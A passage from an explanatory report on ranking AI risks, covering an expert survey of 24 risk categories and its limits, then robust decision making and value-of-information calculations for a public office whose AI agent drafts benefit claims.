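Only 0.05 points separate the five, so their order means little. The order also depends on the measure and the scenario. Competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers and states to race, is level with the top on average severity, but its estimated chance of catastrophe falls to 7% with mitigations, below environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

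MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks. That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the estimates. The experts study AI risk but have no record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues say the results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but a gap that large could separate an estimate of 20% from one of 2%.

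The experts disagreed most about how likely the extreme outcomes were, especially for dangerous capabilities, misalignment and power centralisation, which have no historical record. The 95% intervals in the table understate this disagreement because they measure uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of individual views.

All the experts could also name up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with only 26.8%. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. A list shortened by concern can therefore differ a lot from one shortened by estimated harm, which is a reason for caution about the first step of MITRE's protocol.

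Most importantly for newly found risks, the study ranks a fixed list of 24 categories. It can't show how a new category would compare, and a new risk within a broad category gets no estimate of its own. Even a listed risk can be impossible to rank if the scale doesn't fit it. The list included AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could be harmed, but none of the ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems. The experts struggled to rate it, so Saeri and colleagues left it out of the main figures and warned against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

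The office could use the same method with a dozen people, including caseworkers, advice workers and a clerk from the housing association. They would estimate the six risks separately, compare reasons and estimate again. The form should have a blank row for a risk that isn't on the list and a blank column for a harm that the scale leaves out.

### Actions that help in several scenarios

The office doesn't need to know which risk is largest if one action would help with several of them. This is the idea behind robust decision making, a method associated with the RAND Corporation. Analysts test a plan against many possible futures, often using thousands of computer simulations, look for the conditions in which it fails, and improve it. They don't have to agree on how likely each future is.

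A small version fits on one page. Suppose the office can afford only one of three actions. For each problem that might turn out to be the main one, it estimates how many households each action would protect in a year.

| Action | Mostly wrong drafts | Mostly lapsed claims | Mostly people not applying | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the agent's accuracy | 60 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Have a caseworker check each claim before it closes | 20 | 120 | 20 | 50 |
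| Give people a caseworker's phone number | 40 | 90 | 70 | 30 |

An action's shortfall in a scenario is how many fewer households it protects than the best action for that scenario. For example, if lapsed claims are the main problem, improving accuracy protects 40 households and a check before closing protects 120, so improving accuracy has a shortfall of 80. The phone number is the best action in only one scenario, but its shortfall is never more than 30 households.

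The result depends on which scenarios and actions the office thought of, and one far-fetched scenario can decide it. The table also doesn't show that general measures, such as a phone number or an easy way to reopen a claim, may help with a seventh risk that nobody has found, because a caseworker who answers the phone can hear about any kind of problem.

### The value of finding out more

An office can also rank risks by how much it would gain from investigating them. Information is valuable if it could change a decision, and the gain is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding with the information.

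One risk is that eligible people aren't applying. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the letters are deterring 100 households a year, and the office values the harm at £4,000 per household, or £400,000 a year. Staff could prevent all of this harm by helping applicants over the phone, at a cost of £120,000.

1. Without more information, doing nothing has an expected cost of 20% of £400,000, which is £80,000. This is less than £120,000, so the office would do nothing.
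2. With perfect information, the office would pay £120,000 only if the problem were real. The expected cost is 20% of £120,000, or £24,000. Perfect information is therefore worth £56,000.
3. A real survey makes mistakes. Suppose it detects the problem 80% of the time when it exists, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a positive result is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%, and the chance of missing a real problem is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.
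4. If the office acts only on a positive result, its expected cost is 24% of £120,000 plus 4% of £400,000, or £44,800. The survey is worth £80,000 − £44,800 = £35,200.

If the survey costs £10,000, the office should do it. The 20% chance of a real problem is a guess, but with the other figures unchanged, the survey is worth its price if the chance is between about 9% and 60%. Below that range the office can leave the problem alone, and above it the office should pay for the phone help without doing the survey.

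This method also treats rare, severe harms differently from the matrix. If the harm were £4 million, the survey would be worth its price even at a 0.7% chance. But the method requires the office to have a remedy in mind and to put a price on harm to people, which some staff will find objectionable.

Wrong drafts rank near the bottom of this ranking because more information about them is worth little. The office has already measured the error rate and will work on accuracy whatever another study finds. It should start fixing the drafts and spend its research money on the people who don't apply, even though that risk had the lowest rating in the matrix.
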